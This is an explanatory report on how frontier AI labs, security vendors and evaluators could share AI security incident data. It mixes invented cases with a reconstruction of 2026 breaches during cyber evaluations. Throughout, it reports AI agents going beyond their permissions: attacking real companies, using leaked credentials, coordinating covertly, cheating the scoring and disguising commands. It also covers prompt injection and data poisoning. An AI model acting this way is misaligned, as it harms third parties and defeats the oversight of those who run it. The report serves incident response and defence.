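# Sharing AI security incident data between frontier labs and security vendors

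## What counts as an AI security incident, and who holds the evidence

Sharing AI security incident data means passing records of attacks and intrusions that involve AI systems between the organizations that hold those records. Frontier developers, or frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general AI models. Security vendors, such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, sell detection, response and threat intelligence (knowledge about attackers and their methods). A developer can inspect what passes through its own service, and a vendor can inspect its customers' networks. An incident that runs through both leaves part of its record with each, and the parts tend to stay there. *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), in which the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, invites comments on a proposed exchange, says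 that organizations often investigate AI security incidents internally and keep what they learn to themselves.

### Target, tool or actor

Sharing incident data requires a broad definition of an AI security incident. It is an event in which someone compromises an AI system or uses one to attack others, or in which an AI system itself gains unauthorized access. Three invented cases show how different these events are.

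The simplest kind of AI security incident is an attack on the AI system itself. For example, a contractor might add a few hundred doctored invoices to the data a bank uses to train its fraud detector, so that the detector then fails to flag any invoice with a certain reference number. Stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model, is also an incident of this kind.

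People can also use an AI system as a tool for attacking others. For example, a criminal might open an account with a chatbot provider under a false name and have the model write and debug a program that steals passwords from a chain of dental clinics. The attack harms the clinics, although nobody has tampered with the model.

An AI system can also be the actor in an incident. For example, an online shop has an AI system test the security of its website. The system finds an old file containing a password for the company that processes the shop's card payments, logs in to that company's servers and continues testing there. This is an intrusion into the payment processor's servers, even though no person intended it.

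Researchers have mostly defined the term more narrowly. In *Position*, a draft taxonomy for reporting, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) count an event if it actually or potentially affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. Confidentiality means that information stays out of unauthorized hands, integrity means that it stays accurate and complete, and availability means that authorized users can use the system when they need it. Stealing a model violates confidentiality, for example, and poisoning its training data violates integrity. The taxonomy leaves out offensive uses of AI. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) also concentrate on attacks against AI systems, though they suggest that their scheme could help to describe incidents that the AI caused. Either boundary would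 be awkward for a security vendor, because its customers, such as hospitals, banks and retailers, rarely own a frontier model that could be stolen but could easily be attacked with one.

### Security incidents among other AI harms

Most harm from AI does not involve anyone breaking into a system. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, spent more than 18 months working with experts to define an AI incident. Its post *Name it to tame it* defines one as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could cause such harm but has not done so is an AI hazard. The definition covers both accidental and deliberate harm, so it includes a chatbot recommending a dangerous stunt to a child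 and a wire fraud that uses a faked face.

*When it comes to AI incidents*, another post on the OECD's AI site, which gives its writers' views and not the organization's, distinguishes security incidents from other AI incidents by the presence of an attacker. In its facial recognition example, a camera that keeps failing to recognize people with certain features as human harms them by accident. If people alter their features so that a home security camera will miss them, the same sort of error becomes a security matter. An investigator then needs facts that a report on accidental harm has no fields for: how easy the alteration is, how many people know of it, and whether other products contain the same component. Those facts also determine when to publicize a weakness. Announcing it helps defenders if it is already widely known among attackers, but if few know of it, the usual practice is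 to keep quiet until a fix is ready.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) makes the same distinction, treating unintentional failures as safety problems and deliberate attacks as security problems, but acknowledges that misuse of AI is hard to assign to either category. Other sources use the terms more loosely. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) associates safety with ethical, fair and reliable behaviour, and security with confidentiality, integrity and availability, plus accountability.

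Classifying incidents by intent works badly for the payment processor. By that test, the shop's runaway security check is a safety failure because no one acted maliciously. Yet the processor must still find the way in, close it, and establish what the intruder touched, as any victim of a break-in would. It also cannot know on the first day whether a criminal was behind the login. *When it comes to AI incidents* allows for such doubt by calling for a clear way for a safety incident to become a security incident. It seems simpler to classify incidents by effect, and to treat unauthorized access as a security incident whoever or whatever obtained it.

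### Agents, harnesses and traces

The AI system in the shop example is an agent, meaning an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling software tools. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *AI Threat Glossary* gives everyday examples, such as opening a support ticket, emailing a user or updating a record. The number of steps matters for studying incidents because, with a simple chatbot, one question and one answer may contain the whole event. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an incident with an agent unfolds over a sequence of reasoning, tool use and memory access, and that each component may work as expected while their interaction produces the failure.

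A model by itself only turns input into output. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls the model produces, and feeds back the results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls the harness "scaffolding". Since both the input and the tool calls pass through the harness, it is the natural place to record them. The resulting record, the agent trace, is an ordered log of what the agent was shown, what it produced, which tools it called and what came back. A trace can reveal, for instance, a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in a web page or email so that an agent will treat it as an instruction.

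Security vendors are used to sharing much smaller pieces of data, called indicators. NIST (2017), the US standards institute, defines these as "technical artifacts or observables" that suggest an attack. Examples include a network address, the fingerprint of a malicious file or the name of a misused account. Indicators are valuable because other companies can search their own logs for them within minutes. They may be less decisive for agents than for ordinary malware, because an agent can work from a cloud address that also carries legitimate traffic and can log in with a genuine password.

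A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but failed, or was stopped, before it did harm. The agent's login would have been a near miss if the payment processor's servers had rejected it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, lists how far a risk has materialized as one of seven dimensions on which such systems differ. People can learn from near misses without anyone being harmed, but there are fewer witnesses because the would-be victim may never notice.

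### Who sees what

Four parties can hold evidence about an incident involving an agent: the model's developer; the deployer, the company that uses the model in its own business or product; the victim, usually working with a security vendor; and sometimes an outside evaluator, which tests the model for the developer or a government.

| Party | What it usually sees | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
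| Developer | Prompts and outputs that pass through its service, the accounts behind them, the model's version and training history | What happened on machines outside its service; what the deployer had permitted |
| Deployer | Tool calls and their results, the agent's permissions and passwords, its own instructions to the agent | The model's weights and training data; similar events at other deployers |
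| Victim and its security vendor | Network connections, logins, and activity on the affected machines | The instructions behind the activity; often, whether an agent was involved at all |
| Outside evaluator | The test environment, its rules and limits, and the agent's behaviour in it | Activity in real deployments |

The table describes typical positions, but actual ones vary. If a deployer downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own computers, the developer sees nothing. The developer sees more if it also runs the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues mention OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked in its own browser rather than the user's. Users hold some evidence that no company has, such as which accounts they opened to the agent. An evaluator can examine only as much of the model's internals as the developer allows.

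In the online shop example, each party in the table holds different evidence. The payment processor's vendor sees a login with a valid password from an unfamiliar cloud address, followed by methodical probing of servers, which looks like the work of a thief with a stolen password. The vendor can block the address and cancel the password, but its logs do not show that a machine was carrying out a task for one of the processor's clients. The shop has the trace, which includes the discovery of the password and the login, and the permissions, which covered only its own website. It cannot tell why the model exceeded those permissions or whether the same thing has happened to anyone else. The developer could search for similar behaviour across its customers, but it does not know which servers belong to the shop, so in its logs the episode looks like a customer getting the security test it requested.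 An evaluator may have seen the same model exceed the limits of a test months before, and would recognize the pattern if someone showed it the trace.

The vendor, the developer, the evaluator and the shop could each write an honest report, but only the shop's would come close to describing the AI security incident. The vendor would record a stolen password, the developer ordinary use, and the evaluator an odd laboratory result. The shop would know what the agent did to the processor's machines only from what the tools reported back.

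*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the investigator's side. It distinguishes investigators with access to the model's weights and training data (white-box), those with only a deployment's logs and settings (grey-box), and those with only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour (black-box). In its hypothetical case, an AI assistant at a financial advisory firm steers clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorized transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the document store that the assistant consults, a prompt injection, a model update, or a weak check on the transaction tool. The firm can follow its logs and replay the parts it controls, but it cannot examine the model for signs of poisoning, as the provider can. A regulator who has only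 the outputs must build a substitute model and experiment on it, which gives much less certain findings. According to the paper, no single investigator typically has all the evidence, and there is not yet a standard procedure for outsiders to obtain the rest from a provider.

Records held by different parties are hard to combine. Clocks on different systems disagree, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, and an agent may act under a user's identity or its own, so the account name in the victim's log may not match any in the deployer's. They also describe a semantic gap, in which a low-level log records a click on a region of a web page but not that the click approved something, which is what an investigator needs to know. Developers also keep logs for a limited time. Ezell and colleagues reported that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years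 when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A victim who discovers an intrusion in the sixth week may therefore find that the developer's records no longer exist.

A victim can still act alone. The payment processor can lock the intruder out without learning what the intruder was, but it needs the others' help to find out why the incident happened and whether it will happen again, either to it or to another company.

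### Sharing, reporting and responding

An organization that holds such evidence can pass it on for quite different reasons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often run together. (The Forum is an industry body whose members had signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025.)

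Information sharing is a continuing exchange in which every party gives and receives information. Its purpose is collective learning and prevention, and it doesn't need a particular event to trigger it. Incident reporting starts with a defined event and runs one way, typically from a company to an authority, within a set period after the event. It gives the authority oversight and is usually required by law or an agreement. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it. It happens in real time, and which way information flows depends on who can help.

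The shop's case could involve response, reporting and sharing. The processor and its vendor respond by cutting off the login and calling the shop. If a law applies, one of the companies reports the case to an authority within the deadline. Later, the developer shares what led the model past its limits with other developers and security vendors, so that they can look for the same behaviour.

The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting because companies will limit what they tell an exchange if taking part can trigger a duty to report. Most near misses and odd signals fall below any sensible threshold for formal reports, and the Forum thinks voluntary channels suit them better. It also warns against deadlines that assume the analysis of causes is finished. This warning is more pressing because the evidence is split between organizations, so a company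 may be unable to establish the cause until others give it access to their logs.

The Frontier Model Forum is not a neutral party, because broad reporting duties would fall on companies like its members. It has tried out sharing among six of them: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. One can accept its vocabulary without accepting its preference for narrow duties.

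Security vendors' role in this sharing is unclear. The Forum's brief describes an exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and treats cybersecurity as a neighbouring field with more mature threat intelligence, from which developers could learn. It also says that a developer responding to an incident may hire cybersecurity contractors to find out whether an attacker was involved. The contractor then sees one client's incident, for that client's purposes. To compare that incident with what other customers have seen, or with a second developer's records, the contractor would need a standing arrangement, which response work does not provide.

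## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about sharing

In July 2026, two real companies went through something close to the invented case of the online shop. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. For a week after the break-in ended, Hugging Face could not identify the intruder, and OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked anyone, although its systems held the messages they had sent one another. Several other breaches came to light over the following weeks. For most of these cases, the companies have published enough dates to examine who knew what on which day and whether telling someone else would have changed anything.

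### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the full extent of what the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI also sells. The other, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage.

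OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but some of them reached it from 8 July. They reasoned that Hugging Face might host material relevant to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's production servers by using credentials that its users had left exposed online and flaws in its own systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets there and downloaded four private code repositories.

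OpenAI later let three outside investigators work at its premises for six days. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were involved. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had accidentally received tasks that could not be solved, and looked for ways to cheat.

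These counts are probably accurate to the nearest hundred or so at best. They cover activity up to 13 July, the investigators never received a small fraction of the relevant messages, and METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it.

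Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described more than 17,000 recorded events, which the company had analysed with a model on its own machines after commercial models refused the material. Hugging Face recognized that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from end to end, and that the harness looked like one built for security research. It did not know which model the system used. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions or a freely downloadable model without any, but neither was right.

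The next day, 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its research environment. Responders tied this to ExploitGym but still saw no link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and called Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its investigators knew an attacker had taken them. Those investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI concluded that day that its agents were the likely source of the breach, and said so publicly on 21 July.

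The match relied on a few ordinary indicators: some credentials, a server name and an account name. Nobody needed to hand over an agent trace, and a security vendor holding both lists could have made the same comparison with its existing tools. CrowdStrike did work on the case, but under the one-client arrangement described in the previous section. OpenAI brought it in as part of the response, to assist OpenAI's lawyers and check OpenAI's findings.

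The traces also helped show what the agents wanted. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had gone after the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database. METR, which had about 1,300 transcripts, disagreed. In its view, the agents could already produce the answers but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. A victim trying to work out which data an intruder was after would want to know this.

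Victims' evidence can also help developers. METR found that agents had disguised some of the commands they ran in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Since a developer's own records may be false in places, the developer has good reason to want the victim's records, which the agents could not edit as easily.

Hugging Face's post of 16 July contained no indicators. If the company had passed the server name and the account name to a group of developers that day, assuming it had found them by then, and OpenAI had searched for them at once, the attribution could have come as much as four days sooner. This would not have limited the attack, which had ended on 13 July, but Hugging Face could have stopped guessing sooner about who might come back.

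OpenAI might have gained more, because its tests were still running. On 19 July, agents took over more of its own research infrastructure, in one run using access material that the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs only after that day's alerts. If someone had told it on 16 or 17 July what to look for, it might have stopped the runs before these takeovers.

### Warnings that did not leave OpenAI

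A warning before 11 July would have helped Hugging Face far more than a later one, and OpenAI already had some of the information needed to give it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' habit of leaving each other notes began in training runs in May. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research task used six exposed Hugging Face user tokens (strings that work like passwords) to create a repository on the platform. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed the message board and some forbidden internet use. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server that supplies software packages. OpenAI took the server offline, made fixes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were on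 the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the package server's software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Security teams have had a routine for reporting software flaws to vendors for decades, and here it took about a day. There was no comparable routine for the other discovery, that agents in supposedly separate tests were cooperating. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of this at the time. An exchange for AI incidents would therefore probably have received a report of the software flaw in early July, but not of the cooperation between agents, which mattered more.

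The tokens in May are a harder case. Under the definition used here, using another person's token to create a repository is already an AI security incident, and it happened on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had reported it, Hugging Face could have cancelled those tokens and looked for other exposed ones. The July attack began with that kind of credential. But OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the two episodes, and its report does not establish that the team that saw the forbidden internet use in May also knew it had led to Hugging Face.

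### One testing company and several developers

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records for similar incidents two days later. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 test runs, stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day, and by the second had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems.

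All three involved test environments from Irregular, a company that frontier developers hire to measure how well their models can hack. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

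In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and in four runs Claude attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to continue the attack. In the last, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

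From there the news moved from company to company.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role in the Hugging Face breach |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its records and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organizations |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI of an incident with OpenAI's models |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
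| 4 August | OpenAI publishes the Irregular incident |
| 5 August | Meta confirms an incident |
| September | Google confirms an incident |

OpenAI's discovery and disclosure of its breach are well established, but the breach is undated. In its 4 August post on outside evaluations, OpenAI (2026) says only that the breach occurred in "recent evaluations" and treats it as separate from the Hugging Face breach. As in the first of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and a model exploited the real site.

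Meta disclosed the incident involving its model Muse Spark 1.1 on 5 August, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). A Meta spokesperson quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google was the last to disclose, although ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* had reported in August that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer.

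Irregular was better placed than any of its customers to see that they shared a problem, but it was reluctant to discuss it. In The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, a spokesperson declined to tell the security news site whether other clients had been affected. Irregular explained in its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, that it had timed the post to follow its customers' statements. This is a normal courtesy from a contractor to its clients, but it meant that the public learned of a common cause one developer at a time.

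Irregular's account also differs from Anthropic's on whether the incidents were separate, which matters for any warning. Irregular says all the disclosures go back to a single evaluation scenario and are not materially separate incidents, while Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents with the same root cause are still separate incidents. He also criticized Irregular's post for lacking dates.

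The disagreement matters because other developers needed to check only one exercise if the problem was a badly chosen company name, but everything they had run with Irregular if it was an open internet connection. Anthropic's PyPI case had nothing to do with a company name, so the broader explanation seems right, and a warning based on Irregular's version would have led developers to check too little.

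### What a warning could have prevented

None of the companies running the tests had noticed the first of these breaches, so they could not have warned anyone about it. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. It adds that ordinary monitoring tools are little help because the log of a hacking test is full of expected hacking. Critics quoted by The Record replied that telling expected hacking from a real breach is more or less the service Irregular sells. The evidence was in Anthropic's files for up to three months, but it took only about a day to find once OpenAI's disclosure, a public blog post, had suggested what to look for. This is the clearest benefit of sharing in any of the 2026 cases.

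The PyPI incident comes closest to an exception. PyPI's own security systems caught the attack and removed Claude's package after about an hour, but PyPI had no reason to connect the package with Anthropic, and Anthropic was not checking its transcripts against lists of removed packages. Package names are easy to search for. If registries passed the names of removed packages to AI developers, and developers automatically searched their test records for them, this case might have surfaced within days. Whether that is worth doing depends on how many harmless matches the searches would produce, which nobody seems to have measured.

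Anthropic stopped its tests on Thursday 23 July but did not notify Irregular until the following Monday, and Irregular told OpenAI that Wednesday. Any other customer running the same exercises over the weekend did so without a warning. It is not known whether any of the breaches happened in those days. Irregular says only that it had resolved the issue before Anthropic's post of 30 July.

On 25 July, that same weekend, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, started an evaluation unrelated to Irregular. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access so that the agents could fetch tools as a real attacker would. According to OpenAI's August post, the institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest involved another developer's model, and The Record reports that Anthropic's Mythos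 5 created fake personas and sent phishing emails to real developers. The institute had listed certain systems as out of bounds but had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the open internet. It considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

Anthropic had just seen something very similar. By 24 July it had transcripts of models that treated real systems as part of the game, and it later wrote that clearer instructions about scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. A warning about this on the 24th could have reached the institute a day before its evaluation began. This is the best candidate for an incident that sharing could have prevented, but a warning might not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to draw the lesson within hours of finding the incidents, and the institute would have had to act on it. OpenAI's public disclosure, by then four days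 old, had not led the institute to keep its agents offline.

During the same evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public view. The institute could reconstruct this because it was running both models, but neither developer could have done so from its own records. The institute detected the activity on 28 July, contained it within about an hour, and informed OpenAI on 3 August.

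### Late notice and thin detail

Those six days raise the separate problem that people who know about an incident may be slow to tell those it concerns. The Australian government learned only after a delay that an AI system had gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Agreeing on a contact and a time limit helps with this kind of delay, while better detection does not. By comparison, Anthropic wrote to the affected organizations three days after identifying its incidents, and two of those days were a weekend.

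A developer can also respond promptly and still give other defenders little they can use. Critics said this of Anthropic's handling of GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes the Chinese state sponsors. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that the group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations and had got into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic was the first to detect the campaign, in mid-September. It banned the accounts it identified, and says it notified affected organizations and coordinated with the authorities.

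Security researchers objected that the public report contained too few indicators. It described how the campaign was organized but gave other companies little to search for in their own logs and outsiders little with which to check Anthropic's claims. Anthropic's account partly answers this objection. Anthropic notified the known targets directly, and the attackers relied mostly on common open-source tools, which leave few distinctive signs.

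The Hugging Face breach weakens that answer. The agents in that breach also left few signs that an outsider would have recognized, but an account name and a server name were enough once the right company saw them. An espionage campaign run through a commercial service must have used some network addresses and accounts, and a possible victim that Anthropic had not identified could have searched for them. There can be good reasons to keep such details out of a public report, such as hiding from the attackers how they were detected, but those are reasons to send the details privately to companies that can search for them. Anthropic did something like this on a small scale in July 2026, when it gave PyPI the indicators for Claude's package.

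### What the cases support

An expert ranking by Gekker and colleagues (2026) placed information and incident sharing second in importance but only sixth in cost-effectiveness. The sample was small, so a few different answers could have moved sharing by a place or two. Some of the authors work at Irregular and declare this as a conflict of interest. Irregular has argued for better ways to share information between organizations, and it has an interest in how people understand the incidents of 2026. The ranking suggests that specialists take sharing seriously, but it does not measure what sharing achieves.

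The gap between the two positions makes sense given how much time and money the different kinds of sharing took in these cases. On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared a few credentials and established who the attacker was in less than a day. Finding out why the agents did it took three investigators, more than a thousand long transcripts and, by METR's estimate, about $400,000 in credits for the AI models that helped read them. Faster attribution is therefore the easiest benefit to obtain and the best supported, although in the one case where the dates are known, it would have come after the attack was over.

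The case for warning others about a shared cause is less certain, but such warnings could be more valuable. The case rests mainly on what OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find, and on the days in late July when Anthropic knew of a problem and Irregular's other customers did not. Transcripts would make such warnings more precise, and Irregular concludes that companies should agree on a framework for sharing them before the next incident. Few companies would want to negotiate access to a rival's transcripts while they are responding to an incident.

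Labs can share only the incidents they detect. Until Anthropic started reading its transcripts on 23 July, an exchange would have had nothing useful to pass on to the organizations that Claude entered in the spring. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, and that METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to independent investigation.

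## What an incident record must contain

Much of the evidence about an agent's behaviour disappears when its session ends, unless someone arranged beforehand to keep it. James Perry, who leads incident response at CrowdStrike, described AI infrastructure as "ephemeral, often unlogged" in the programme for a workshop that NIST (2026) held in May. To log incidents systematically, as METR wants, developers need a list of what to save.

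The invented case of the online shop, with a few details added, can show what belongs on that list. Suppose the agent found the old password file at two in the morning. It then read a help page where the payment processor invited merchants to test their connection at any time, decided that the invitation covered the processor's servers, and logged in. The processor reworded the page the next day. Ten fields are enough to record the incident.

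| Field | Entry for the shop's incident | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Hosted model with its dated version number; temperature 1.0; harness version 4.2 | Developer, shop |
| System prompt | "Find weaknesses in our website and report them" | Shop |
| Inputs | The old password file; a copy of the help page as it stood at 02:11 | Shop |
| Outputs and recorded reasoning | "The processor invites merchants to test, so its servers are in scope" | Shop; developer, while its logs last |
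| Tool calls and results | One successful login, then 212 requests to six servers | Shop; the processor sees the other end |
| Identities | Agent "site-check-3" under the shop's security account; the developer's request identifiers; a cloud address | Shop, developer, cloud provider |
| Permissions and credentials | Permission for the shop's website only, on a network open to any address; credential CRED-1, merchant login 8841, without its password | Shop; processor, as issuer |
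| Human approvals | An engineer approved a "website scan" at 01:50; nobody approved the login | Shop |
| Alerts | The harness warned of traffic to an outside domain at 02:20; the engineer opened the warning at 08:40 | Shop |
| Timestamps | 01:50 to 02:52 universal time, 3 March; the processor's clock runs 40 seconds fast | All parties |

The most detailed proposal for what to record is SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which the Open Secure AI Alliance put forward in August 2026. The alliance includes more than 120 organizations, among them Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Members would preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026) counts nine categories, including human approvals. The Linux Foundation says SAFE's reviews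 would cover monitoring and human operations as well as models and tools, so reviewers would also need to know about alerts.

TinyFish argues that an event without the listed evidence becomes invisible to institutions. This claim seems too strong for break-ins, since Hugging Face noticed one with almost none of that evidence. It is more convincing for near misses, where the deployer's log may be the only trace. The list is still a draft, and it would not bind every major lab. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance.

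### What each field is for

An incident record must include the model's version so that other companies can check whether they run the same system and might therefore have the same problem. A product name is too vague, because a developer can change the model behind the name and a deployer can change the harness around the model. Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to give the exact version of the model and the system, and they want developers to log what they change in each new version. If an update the week before the incident had made the shop's model more persistent, only the developer could find that out.

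The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives in every session, shows whether an agent broke a rule or was never given one. The shop's prompt did not mention other companies' servers, so an investigator would blame the instructions at least as much as the model. If the agent had ignored an explicit limit, the developer's other customers would have reason to worry.

Inputs and outputs help explain why the agent acted as it did. Without them, much can remain unclear, as with EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories do not establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for its user's request or recognized it as malicious and complied anyway. Recorded reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an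 answer, might have settled this.

However, a model's recorded reasoning is not always reliable evidence of why it acted. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning did not match how they reached their answers, and other research in which penalizing models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it. An investigator should therefore treat the shop agent's remark about the help page as a lead to test.

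*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that both the deployer and the tool provider could log a tool call. The deployer's log better shows how the tool affected the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's log better shows what the tool did. The shop's trace contains whatever the 212 requests returned, but only the processor can tell whether those files belonged to real customers. Ezell and colleagues also propose that developers record the tool's state before, during and after its use.

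An incident record must include permissions because a valid login does not show that anyone wanted the agent there. RockCyber, a security practitioner's blog, describes an agent that holds valid credentials, stays within its access, and still does something its user never intended. This can happen when an agent hands a task to a second agent without passing on the user's restrictions. The record must therefore include the permissions of every agent in the chain and some way to join their logs.

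The record replaces live credentials with references. A label such as "CRED-1" lets a reader follow one password through the trace, and the merchant login number lets the processor find the account and cancel it, but neither lets anyone log in. A hash of the password would be riskier, because a reader could try common passwords until one produced the same hash.

The entry for each human approval should include what the engineer saw on the screen. A log with only "approved, 01:50" doesn't show whether the engineer approved a website scan or a login at another company.

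An incident record must include any alerts and how the team responded to them, so that readers can tell whether the team failed to notice the problem or failed to act on it. A column in SC Media, a security trade publication, recommends recording whether earlier testing flagged the behaviour, whether monitoring caught it, and what the team did about any warning. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has conceded some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The SAFE draft would require members to report an agent that keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized. Whether such an event is reportable would therefore depend on when the operator first became suspicious, which the record needs to show.

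An incident record needs timestamps with a stated time zone, so that events from different parties' records can be put in one order. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, a law firm's note to clients, dates the agents' escape in the Hugging Face case to around 9 July, while OpenAI's report puts them on the internet from 8 July. They may both be right, because Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, which was still the evening of 8 July in California.

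Some of this can stay with the company. Ezell and colleagues propose putting the version, basic facts about the tools and a redacted log in the incident report. Developers and deployers would keep the complete logs and the change history, and give them to investigators on request.

### The harness as a flight recorder

Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios he thinks of the harness as the agent's flight recorder because it has "visibility into everything the agent is doing". He said that if cybersecurity experts could read it after an accident, they could better determine which controls the industry needs.

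Like a flight recorder, an agent's harness can save every input and tool call in order, so investigators need not have guessed in advance which step would matter. But a flight recorder is aboard the aircraft when it crashes, whereas a harness usually stays on its own machine while the damage happens on someone else's. When Claude uploaded its malicious package to PyPI, the harness could record the upload, but it could record a stranger's computer installing the package only through whatever the package sent back.

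The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* describes an agent system in which the harness requests an action and a separate layer allows or blocks it at the affected system. A record of the request therefore cannot replace a record from the system that received it.

Hugging Face needed both kinds of record. The agent had used a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the sandbox's logs and matched them with logs from its own platform. Many of the commands were in encrypted pieces, and Hugging Face deciphered most of these pieces with the help of openly available models. The total excludes any actions it could not recover.

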